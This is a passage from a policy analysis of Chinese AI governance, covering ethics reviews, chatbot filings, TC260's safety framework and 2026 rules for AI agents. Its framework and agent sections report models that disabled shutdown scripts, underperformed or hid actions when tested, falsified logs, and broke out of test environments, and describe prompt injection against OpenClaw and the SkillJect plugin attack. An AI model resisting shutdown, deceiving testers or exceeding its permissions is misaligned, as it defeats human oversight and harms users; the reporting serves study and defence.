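The second category closely resembles the public-opinion trigger, the test for who must file with the CAC. A chatbot developer could therefore have to satisfy both an expert panel and the CAC. Under Article 26 of the measures, a project may not need the expert re-examination if a filing or licensing procedure already includes ethical requirements. The article mentions the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI, but leaves open who decides whether a filing covers ethics well enough.

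Geopolitechs writes in its introduction that companies must submit proof of an ethics review when they file an algorithm. None of the articles it translates creates that duty. Article 26 instead lets a company use its CAC filing to avoid the expert panel. The two procedures divide the work differently:

| | Ethics review | Generative AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | MIIT | CAC |
| What it covers | Research and development with ethical risks | Public services that meet the public-opinion trigger |
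| First check | The company's ethics committee | The company's self-assessment |
| Outside check | Experts, usually organised by the province, for listed projects | Provincial CAC, then central CAC |
| Who decides | The company's ethics committee | CAC |

In the fragmented authoritarianism view, Article 26 would be a bargain in which MIIT gained its own review and the CAC kept its existing procedure. That is plausible, since both agencies worked on the draft, but a simpler explanation is that the article reduces duplicate compliance work, which companies had complained about. In either case, a chatbot may avoid review by the expert panel because it has passed a test that does not cover help with weapons or deception.

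The ethics measures refer violations to existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law and the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, rather than setting their own fines. Companies must register their committees and the projects on the expert list with a national platform, and submit annual reports. This gives the state a record of some research it could not see before, but only of projects whose leaders recognise that their work belongs on the list.

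In May 2026, MIIT began piloting the system in provinces and cities that already host national pilot zones for AI industrial innovation, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). These places have the most projects to review and probably the most experts, but they also have the most to lose if reviews slow their companies down.

### AI Plus and the ministries that promote it

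AI Plus is the government's programme to spread AI through the economy and public services. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for the use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In DigiChina's forum on the new Five-Year Plan, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, describes AI as the plan's organising logic for transforming industry. The plan supports government purchases of computing services and promises cheaper computing power for small companies.

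The CAC also promotes the programme. It was one of eight bodies that signed the "AI + Manufacturing" plan published in January 2026, along with MIIT, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) (CSET, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, 2026). The CAC and MIIT therefore both promote and regulate AI, although the CAC's strongest powers are over content and MIIT's work centres on industry.

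MIIT can use figures to show its success at promoting AI, but such figures would not reflect an ethics committee's decision to stop a dangerous project. One of the ministry's directors told a conference in Beijing that China had more than 6,600 AI companies and an AI industry worth over 1.2 trillion yuan, about US$180 billion. More than 30 per cent of large manufacturers were using AI, according to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*.

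The economic agencies also compete with one another. Asia Society describes the NDRC as an increasingly important coordinator of AI policy, with influence over chips, data centres and foreign deals. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang formally oversees it, but another vice premier, He Lifeng, keeps a network of officials inside it. The NDRC can take over a sensitive case from MOFCOM, as it did with Manus.

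Companies can also resist officials. The National Data Administration, established in 2023, wants large technology firms to share more of their data through a national market. Asia Society reports that firms resisted the agency's early attempts to list their data because the data are commercially valuable.

### Who speaks for China in talks with the United States

The Foreign Ministry led China's side in the first government talks on AI with the United States, held in Geneva in May 2024. Trade negotiators took over in 2026. He Lifeng, who oversees China's trade talks, met the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in New York on 20 September, and their teams discussed AI and economic matters, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A Commerce Ministry spokesman called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism,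 according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The Foreign Ministry soon began to speak publicly about the same talks. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that after Xi visited Washington later that month, the ministry announced another round for November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun then referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue" and called for the United Nations to have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. But officials were still preparing the next round, planned for 27 November, under the trade mechanism, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper.

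He Lifeng's involvement partly solved the problem of rank, because a vice premier with allies in the NDRC can do more to align agencies than the Foreign Ministry or MOFCOM can. As Asia Society explains, the Foreign Ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical knowledge to direct the CAC, MIIT or the NDRC. MOFCOM has export controls and other trade tools, but it cannot align the security and industrial agencies either.

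He has less obvious authority over the dangers the two governments may discuss. Bessent suggested that future rounds could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In China, the police, the intelligence service, the armed forces and several research institutes each have some of the relevant knowledge. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network that includes many of the institutes. It does not test models itself, but several of its members do.

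Military AI is beyond the negotiators' authority. After Trump and Xi met again in Asia, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should never take major military actions on its own, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Xi could settle this himself because he commands the armed forces. This fits Lieberthal and Oksenberg's theory that a question that divides powerful bodies has to go to someone above them.

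The incident channel depends much more on the agencies below. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree which incidents to report to each other, and probably assign technical staff to the work. The disclosure duty that the NDRC announced in November would help only if it became binding. Otherwise, Chinese officials might learn about an accident too late to warn anyone.

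Geopolitechs predicted in September 2025 that a new world AI body would represent China and its allies abroad while the CAC focused on domestic rules. China has since created such a body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, but its own ministries still handle the talks with Washington.

### Cities that pay AI companies and check them

Cities compete for AI companies by offering subsidies. Many issue computing vouchers, which pay part of a company's bill for renting chips to train or run a model. Shenzhen announced up to 500 million yuan a year in such vouchers in December 2024, and Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, had promised up to 250 million yuan a year a few months earlier. In July 2025 Shanghai offered 1 billion yuan (roughly US$140 million), made up of 600 million in computing vouchers, 300 million for using AI models and 100 million for training data.

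The first local AI laws served the same purpose. Shanghai's 2022 law provides for a list of minor violations that officials will not punish. Shenzhen's law, from the same year, allows companies to try out low-risk AI products that meet advanced international standards before China has set its own. Both laws also include ethics rules.

The conflict of interest is clearest in Shanghai, where the city government subsidises AI companies with vouchers. Because Shanghai has the rank of a province, its own CAC office receives these companies' chatbot filings and tests the chatbots first. A different department issues the vouchers, but both answer to the same city leaders. Companies in Shenzhen and Hangzhou file one level up, with the CAC offices of Guangdong and Zhejiang, where provincial leaders also want AI companies to succeed. Where a local government also pays a reward for filing, a rejection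 can cost the company money and hurt the government's own record.

A lenient provincial office cannot approve a new model alone, because the central CAC conducts a second review, and the office risks embarrassment if Beijing finds forbidden answers that it missed. This check is weaker for apps that need only provincial registration. The ethics measures have a similar weakness, because a department chosen by the provincial government organises the experts for most companies and no central body has to approve the result.

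Local regulators have nevertheless acted against companies in their own cities, as the Shanghai CAC did in June 2025 over Zhumengdao and unapproved AI services. Both cases involved problems that were easy to see and that Beijing had told its local offices to look for. A city's support for its companies is more likely to weaken safety checks when the danger is hidden and higher officials aren't asking about it, as with a model that can help make a pathogen but gives inoffensive answers to questions about Chinese history.

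Outsiders cannot yet measure how strict each province is. The CAC lists the chatbots that pass, but not the applications that provincial offices reject. The number of approved chatbots in each province therefore reflects how many AI companies are based there as well as how strict officials are. A fair comparison would need rejection rates and waiting times for similar models in different provinces.

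### When Beijing overrides local interests

Data centres are the best-documented case in which local governments' interests in AI clashed with Beijing's. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's forum that local governments raced to build them to meet digital targets, often without considering the electricity supply or whether anyone needed the computing power. This left many small data centres competing for scarce AI chips. The Five-Year Plan now calls for coordinated and orderly construction, which Schaefer interprets as central planners taking back control over where data centres go. The theory of fragmented authoritarianism fits the local building race but doesn't fully account for Beijing's response.

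Angela Zhang emphasises those limits in the same forum. She argues that China's hierarchy can quickly align laws, permits and local experiments once the leadership considers a sector strategic. For example, she writes that driverless taxis operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, while only six American cities have commercial services, even though American companies started experimenting years earlier. But Chinese cities wanted this technology as much as Beijing did, so the example is better evidence that China can promote AI quickly than that it can restrain local governments.

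The regulation of chatbot content is stronger evidence that Beijing restrains local governments. Cities want successful chatbot companies, but the central CAC still makes the final decision on new models and regularly orders its provincial offices to run enforcement campaigns. The Manus case also shows that Beijing can stop a profitable deal when it wants to keep technology in the country.

Asia Society argues that Xi has deliberately balanced the portfolios of senior leaders so that agencies with overlapping duties check one another and no subordinate becomes too powerful. This would help explain some of the fragmentation, and why the leadership does not put one agency in charge of AI. On this view, Xi could end a dispute between ministries when he chose to, but he would have to know that it mattered.

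Frontier models make this difficult because someone first has to recognise the danger and explain it to the leadership. Asia Society finds that no Chinese agency both specialises in evaluating the risks of frontier models and has authority across the ministries involved. The institutes that can test these models cannot order a company to stop. The CAC and the police have much stronger powers but were not set up to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

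## The AI Safety Governance Framework and loss of control

TC260, the CAC's standards committee, has described the dangers of frontier models in its AI Safety Governance Framework since 2024. It has issued a new version each September, and each goes further than the last on loss of control. TC260 cannot order a company to stop a dangerous project, and no company has to follow the framework, so the framework's effect depends on the standards and rules that officials base on it.

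### From a distant possibility to reported behaviour

TC260 released version 1.0 of the framework on 9 September 2024. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, explains in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) that the committee wanted to promote consensus among governments, companies and researchers. AI Safety in China described the framework as China's first to deal substantially with frontier risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the drafters could not rule out that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. They listed this possibility among AI's indirect effects, along with lost jobs and data centres' electricity use.

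Version 2.0 added that AI might first make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. It also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" one of the framework's principles. A later expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

TC260 also acknowledged in 2025 that people could misuse open-source models, a sensitive subject in a country whose companies give away many of their best models. Sheehan and Singer considered the acknowledgement significant but the proposed remedy unsatisfying. TC260 proposed to strengthen assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation and open-source models to the products built on them. That could help a company that builds on a flawed model, but it would do little to stop someone from downloading a sound model and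 removing its safeguards.

| Version | Released | Main additions | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Three categories of risk, with general countermeasures | AI may one day seek power and compete with people for control |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Risk grading, instructions for each stage of a system's life, misuse of open-source models | A sudden leap in intelligence may come first; prevention becomes a principle |
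| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Separate risks for AI agents and robots, more detail on regulatory sandboxes | Some models have resisted shutdown and deceived testers; AI has begun to improve itself |

TC260 presented version 3.0 at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week in Jinan. The drafters included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean commentary, reports that 26 research institutes, universities and companies took part. The national computer emergency response team had organised the drafting of version 2.0.

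### Three categories of risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) sorts risks by where they come from. Inherent risks are weaknesses in the technology itself, such as a model that invents facts, poisoned training data or a faulty chip. Application risks arise when people use AI or connect it to other systems. Derivative risks are AI's wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, including the possible loss of human control over AI.

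The same danger can appear in more than one category. In version 3.0, TC260 lists behaviour that deviates from expectations as an inherent risk of models. To complete a task, a model may take system permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get around safeguards, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. Such behaviour could lead to loss of control, and TC260 treats it as a flaw that some models already have.

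The drafters support this with industry reports. In these reports, some models that were told to shut down changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. In other cases, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and into real systems outside. The drafters do not name any models, but the last description resembles the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

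TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a system and to trust safety test results. A CAC official with a test account might see only how a model behaves once it has detected the test. The company might be misled in the same way during its self-assessment and report a false result in good faith.

Cyberattacks are a separate group of application risks. AI lets attackers give orders in ordinary language and could let them build weapons that attack by themselves. The AI Safety Governance Framework also describes an agent that receives a legitimate task, forms its own intention to attack, and breaks into another system to complete the task. In a severe case, this could cause a large-scale incident without warning.

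The AI Safety Governance Framework identifies weaknesses in both open and closed models. A closed model's developer designs its safety mechanisms alone, and outsiders have difficulty auditing them. Users of an open model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot fix every copy.

The framework covers political concerns as well as these technical ones. TC260 counts other countries' export controls as an inherent risk, because they could cut off the supply of chips and software. OhmyNews notes that the framework also covers threats to ideological security and "cognitive warfare", which American proposals on frontier models leave out. A Chinese official can therefore use the framework to justify a test for dangerous behaviour, tighter censorship or more spending on domestic chips.

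### Innovation as the first priority

In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which can then make further improvements. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it. This goes further than version 2.0, which described the leap as a possible future event and did not suggest that it had begun.

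The AI Safety Governance Framework calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority". It also makes preventing safety risks the "starting point and end point" of the work and promises to study consensus rules for dealing with catastrophic risk. These phrases do not settle what should happen when safety and development conflict, but the Framework adds that officials should tolerate new technology and give it room for mistakes, for example in sandboxes, while acting promptly against risks to the public, national security or human survival.

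Wen Yuheng, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, rejects a fixed balance. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), he says the level of protection should depend on the specific risks that officials and companies find as they innovate. This works best where a company can test a product on a small scale and fix problems. A sandbox suits a delivery robot that might bump into a pedestrian much better than the kind of model TC260 itself describes, which can break out of sandboxes.

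The promise on catastrophic risk is also limited, because TC260 promises only to study rules and gives no date or list of the dangers they should cover. "Consensus" could mean agreement among Chinese experts or among governments. The AI Safety Governance Framework separately calls for a broadly agreed global governance framework, which the World AI Cooperation Organization would help build. If the rules on catastrophic risk had to wait for that agreement, China's own developers could be without them for years.

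### What developers, providers and users should do

TC260 assigns responsibilities to the developers of models, the companies that provide services and the people who use them. Its instructions follow the stages of a system's life, an arrangement it introduced in version 2.0 with more than 30 measures. Geopolitechs gives examples from that version:

| Stage | Who mainly acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
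| Research and development | Developer | Keep a way to return to an earlier version of the model |
| Building and deployment | Service provider | Check other companies' tools for vulnerabilities |
| Operation | Service provider | Keep logs and watermark the output |
| Use | User | Avoid entering sensitive data or relying on AI too much |

Version 3.0 keeps the four stages and asks developers to check safety during training, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. The CAC's chatbot filing covers training only indirectly, when officials ask what data a company used. Checks during training could reveal a dangerous ability before anyone outside the company has access to the model.

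The state's main tasks are to improve rules and standards and strengthen monitoring, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Companies should build safety into every step, including a product's withdrawal. Industry associations should collect examples of good practice and pass on news of incidents.

Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results and the regulator should review some cases. That would be stricter than the current procedure for chatbots, in which a company may do the whole assessment itself. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said in the same broadcast that China urgently needed regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safeguards. His centre helped write the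 framework, so its drafters know that some of the testing they recommend does not yet exist.

Zhao points out another gap in the framework, which gives independent evaluators no legal right to follow a model's training. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI laboratories with such continuing access. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but they have no permanent presence in laboratories. An evaluator who watched the training could compare a model's results over many weeks, and so would have a better chance of noticing that the model had learned to perform worse in tests.

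### How the grading works

TC260 grades an AI system's risk by where people use it, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The first appendix to version 3.0 sets out the grading principles, and OhmyNews reports five levels. The aim is to match precautions to the level, so that a small company with a harmless product does not need the same controls as the operator of a power station.

An AI agent that balances the load on a city's electricity network would be at or near the top of the scale because it would score high on all three factors. The setting is dangerous, since a mistake could cut off power to a hospital. The agent is highly autonomous, since it switches lines without waiting for an engineer, and its decisions affect millions of people. A chatbot that tells museum visitors the opening hours would be near the bottom. The electricity company could lower the agent's risk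 by having an engineer approve every switch, or by testing the agent in one small district first.

These three measures suit a finished application better than a frontier model that is still in the laboratory. The model that finds software flaws for its developer's own engineers is highly capable, but two of the three measures would lower its grade because it has few users and no application outside the company. The danger of theft or escape would be just as great however many users it had. A grader could correct for this by giving capability more weight than the number of users.

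The grading becomes useful once someone attaches duties to each level. According to OhmyNews, national standards follow from the framework, detailed rules for each industry follow from the standards, and companies then grade their own systems. Each company therefore makes the initial decision about its own level, and a lower level would save it money.

### From the framework to an emergency guideline

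Wen expects that regulators may use the framework as a benchmark when supervising AI products. Following it may also help a company win users' trust. Sheehan and Singer described version 2.0 as a standards roadmap, so companies can use it to see what TC260 is likely to work on next. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that companies and their customers could jointly write association standards, some of which might later become industry or national ones.

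On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0 of the framework came out, TC260 published practice guidelines for AI emergencies, which turn a general aim in the framework into a procedure. According to AI Safety in China, they tell companies how to classify a security incident, grade its seriousness and respond. A week is too short to write guidelines from a new framework, so the committee must have prepared the two documents side by side. The guidelines are therefore better evidence of a single programme of work than of the framework's influence on later standards.

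The guidelines do not explicitly address frontier risks. They suit incidents such as a chatbot revealing one user's conversations to another, where the company can suspend the service, find the fault and inform the people affected. If a model copied itself to a rented server abroad, suspending the service would leave the copy running, and the company would need help from the server's owner and perhaps from a foreign government. In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 puts emergency response under the principle of preventing loss of control, so a future edition of the guidelines could cover such a case.

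AI Safety in China reported in 2026 that TC260 had set up a working group on AI safety and published a 90-page report on agents. The report mostly covered ordinary problems such as data leaks, but it also suggested limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on agents that listed "operational loss of control" among the security risks, and TC260 added an appendix on agents in version 3.0.

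### What China's leaders said in 2026

Premier Li Qiang warned at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian in June that humanity could end up "losing control" of AI if governments were slow to regulate it. This account comes from the OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

In July, Xi Jinping attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's biggest AI gathering, for the first time and called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research institute that favours international limits on AI, quotes the remark. Xi also asked for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Two months later, TC260 used almost the same list in version 3.0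 of the framework.

The influence seems to have run in both directions. Once Xi had spoken of loss of control, any official could safely do the same, but the committee had warned of it in 2024 and made preventing it a principle in 2025, well before his speech. Matt Sheehan, in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, attributes the growing attention mainly to advances in the technology, but also to groups inside China that raised the issue and gained some traction with the leadership.

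In the same speech Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). He was criticizing American restrictions on chips and technology. Chinese officials fear that Washington could use AI safety as another reason for such restrictions.

Shortly before version 3.0 appeared, the CAC drew attention to loss of control and the risks of combining AI with biology, as AI Safety in China reported on 10 September. The CAC's attention to biological risk is particularly notable because the chatbot standard contains no test for it.

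State security minister Chen Yixin was more concerned with foreign attacks. In his 13 September article, he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. His examples are reasons for stronger defences against American models. Making sure that Chinese developers can control their own models is a separate problem, but just as real. A month before his article appeared, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

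### Preparation for rules or diplomacy?

Version 3.0 came out shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The day after its release, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited it when reporters asked about American researchers' warnings, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). TC260 had also published the text in English. The framework's appendix on trustworthy AI includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. These principles are meant for other governments and have little to do with how engineers build models.

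Some American analysts doubt that Beijing's interest in safety goes much further than this. Hart, an analyst quoted in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), said that China had used earlier talks mainly to gather information about the United States and often sent diplomats without technical expertise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is largely unwilling to make robust international commitments on AI safety or to keep them, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. Both criticisms are about China's conduct abroad, and a government that is an unreliable treaty partner could still impose strict rules on its own companies.

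The release date is weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose, since TC260 also published the first two versions during cybersecurity week. The named drafters are technical bodies, and some of the work has led to guidance that companies can use. Kendra Schaefer also thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously. She argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China plans a good deal of regulation but will not accept that its own progress is the problem. This explains how state media could attack Amodei's proposal to slow frontier development in the same month that TC260 warned about self-improving AI.

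Researchers in China also increased their monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times. But only five of China's ten leading developers had reported a safety evaluation with any model they released over the past year.

Official experts have not agreed on how urgent loss of control is. AI Safety in China reports that, between versions 2.0 and 3.0, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Sheehan similarly judged in ChinaTalk that Beijing had raised the subject but had not settled its position. He was describing the period before Mythos, and version 3.0 uses stronger language. But its promise to study catastrophic risk is also what one would expect from a government that is still deciding.

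The case for preparation is therefore strongest for agents and security incidents, where TC260 and the CAC have already issued more specific guidance. On catastrophic risk, China has so far issued warnings and offered to discuss rules, which serves its diplomacy whether or not any rules follow. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change Beijing's calculation, at least on the release of open-weight models. She expects, based on China's response to Covid-19, that it would then shut outsiders out rather than share what had happened.

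## Rules for AI agents in 2026

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company's files. Chinese regulators began to focus on agents in 2026, after OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread rapidly through the country. The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a national policy on agents in May, and TC260 is now in charge of a mandatory security standard. Until that standard takes effect, nearly all guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary.

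### Why the chatbot rules do not fit

A chatbot's user reads an answer and decides what to do with it, whereas an agent's user gives an instruction and may see only the result. TC260 warns that a reasoning error can lead directly to a real operation when an agent has weak safeguards and can go online, run programs and change files. The operation may damage other people's systems, such as a supplier's website or a client's accounts, even though their owners never chose to use the agent.

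The chatbot standard does not measure this danger because its 31 risks concern what a model writes. Filtering out a bad answer before anyone reads it does not undo an agent's actions, such as deleting a file. In early 2026, CAICT, MIIT's think tank, tested agents that run on users' own devices. According to AI Safety in China, the agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

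Researchers at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and the state telecoms operator China Mobile found a similar problem in ten leading models. They set up dilemmas in which an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight models misbehaved more than 65 per cent of the time, AI Safety in China reports. Some falsified logs and hid errors when they were likely to be shut down. Models with better reasoning did not behave better; they deceived less but broke rules openly more often. The researchers designed the dilemmas to provoke misconduct, so the figures do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary office work.

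### OpenClaw

People can install OpenClaw on their own computers or a cloud server, and add plugins that give it new abilities. On 5 February 2026, MIIT issued the first official warning through its vulnerability database, about "relatively high security risks" in some versions.

In mid-March CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, explained how OpenClaw could go wrong. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page, and OpenClaw might follow them and leak the user's data. It might also misinterpret the user's instructions or load a malicious plugin. A week later the Ministry of State Security published a manual warning that the software could spread misinformation. The title, "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", was a joke about OpenClaw's lobster mascot and drew more than a million views on Rednote.

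The warning about plugins was well founded. In an experiment called SkillJect, researchers hid malicious code in the helper scripts of add-ons for programming agents. The documentation contained instructions that triggered the code but would have looked harmless to a user who read them before installing the add-on. According to AI Safety in China, the attack worked 95 per cent of the time across four language models, compared with 11 per cent for cruder attempts.

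Officials soon began to give practical instructions as well as warnings. CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers, and TC260 drafted a guide to installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw. The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) concentrated on cloud providers, collecting good practices and running security tests. This was sensible because regulators can easily find a cloud company, while an open-source program that people install themselves may have no service provider to summon.

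Companies and research institutes also responded. Security firms published advice on installing the software safely, and Tsinghua University and Ant Group proposed a framework for protecting it throughout its life. Researchers from CAICT and two universities disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch. Thirteen Chinese companies had already signed AIIA's safety commitments on agents in early February, before most of the official warnings.

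The episode helped move agents up the standards agenda. TC260 set up its AI safety working group on 20 March under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, with vice-chairs from CNCERT, CAICT, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre. In April the committee made agent safety one of its six priorities for the year. Experts were already drafting two relevant standards before the OpenClaw episode: a national standard on agent security and an industry standard on the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools. AI Safety in China expected the episode to speed up that work considerably.

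### The policy of May 2026

The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued their policy on AI agents on 8 May. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) presents it as part of the AI Plus programme. An official said in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) that agents' autonomy and wide permissions had created risks of privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and uncontrolled behaviour. But most of the policy promotes agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026) translates it in full. Ten of the policy's 38 points deal with safety and governance, while 19 describe uses, from crop advice to court paperwork.

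The policy lists "loss of operational control" as a technical risk, after data poisoning, privacy leaks, tampering with algorithms and system vulnerabilities, but does not define it. The phrase could cover both an agent that makes the same payment twice by mistake and one that resists being switched off, and these need very different precautions.

The policy also calls for a better ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. In the Chinese and English versions published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, this appears in a point about improving the tools for building agents. The point names no company that must act and sets no deadline, so the CAC would struggle to punish anyone for ignoring it. A Reuters report carried by The Standard (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper, describes it as a requirement on developers, which is stronger than the text.

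Users have a right to know what an agent decides on its own and to make the final decision. The policy calls for clear boundaries between three kinds of decision: those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may make alone. An office agent might be free to sort files but need permission to email a customer. The policy does not assign any action to a category or name the body that should. The right to make the final decision is of little use if the agent has already done something irreversible, so its value depends on which actions the agent must ask about first.

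How closely officials supervise an agent depends on where people use it. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the CAC and the relevant ministries will decide which uses to allow and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the policy relies on companies' self-assessments, information reporting, platforms' rules and industry self-regulation.

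The policy is vaguest about who is responsible when different companies develop, deploy and use an agent. It encourages platforms and service providers to write fair user agreements that set out each side's rights and duties, and industry bodies to run a voluntary credit system that penalises abuses such as hiding defects. A large platform can write an agreement that shifts most of the risk to its customers, and such agreements leave out third parties. TC260's framework separates the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, but like the policy, it does not bind companies.

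Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts think American warnings about runaway agents assume unlimited resources and permissions, when people can cap an agent's computing power and spending, restrict its access or shut it down. That argument depends on agents being unable to get around those limits. The Standard reported that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass test environments and attack real systems. Two weeks later, TC260 gave a similar warning in its framework. The regulators were more worried about the limits in September than the May policy suggests, but they have not amended it.

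### Standards for agents

Standards bodies have begun to fill in the details:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June | Series on connecting agents, GB/Z 185 | Published as technical guidance |
| 27 June | General security requirements for agent applications | Mandatory standard; drafting approved |
| 1 July | TC260 guideline on deploying and using agents | Published; voluntary |
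| 29 July | TC260 guide on security when agents interact | Draft for comment |
| 14 September | Agent appendix in TC260's framework | Published; voluntary |

The June series sets out how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and use outside tools. It contains seven documents according to *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026), but eight according to *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (马, 2026). The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) led the work, with more than 30 companies and institutions, including Huawei and Tsinghua University. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) compares the agents' identities to identity cards. These identities could help a company trace an unexpected change in its files to a particular agent, but they would be less useful against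 an attacker, who has good reason not to register.

TC260 added two guides in July. The first helps people and organisations assess, deploy, operate and retire agents securely, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. It follows much the same sequence as the OpenClaw draft. The second covers how agents interact with one another and with outside tools. The committee took comments on it until 12 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation* (2026).

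More standards will follow if TC260 keeps to the plan in its spring report on agents. The report identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, six of them for the next one to two years. The first would be a general security framework, and others would cover testing, cooperation between agents and the classification of agents' uses by risk.

The mandatory standard matters most, because companies will have to obey it. The national standards authority, 国家标准委 (2026), approved the project on 27 June, along with 28 others. It assigned the standard to the CAC's Party office, put TC260 in charge of the technical work, and allowed 18 months, so the drafters should finish around the end of 2027. If companies then get about six months to prepare, as they did for the labelling rules, the standard would take effect in 2028. No draft for public comment seems to have appeared yet.

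The named drafters are China Mobile, CESI and CNCERT. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei, which helped write the chatbot standard, are not among them, though the notice tells the drafters to consult widely. CNCERT does have experience with OpenClaw. The standard's title is the only public indication of its scope, and the word "application" suggests that it will deal more with the use of agents than with the training of their underlying models. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) expects the standard to extend China's rules beyond content and training data to systems that act on their own. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first mandatory standard of its kind in the world.

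Until then, the second appendix of TC260's framework is the committee's main guidance on managing agents' risks. At about nine pages, it is longer than the other two appendices combined. The framework's main text describes four kinds of weakness in agents. An agent may have more permissions than it needs or have its identity stolen. It may misread its user's intention or drift from the task while planning. The tools it calls may be hijacked or return false data. Its memory may be inaccurate, corrupted by an attacker or stolen.

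### An agent deletes a client's records

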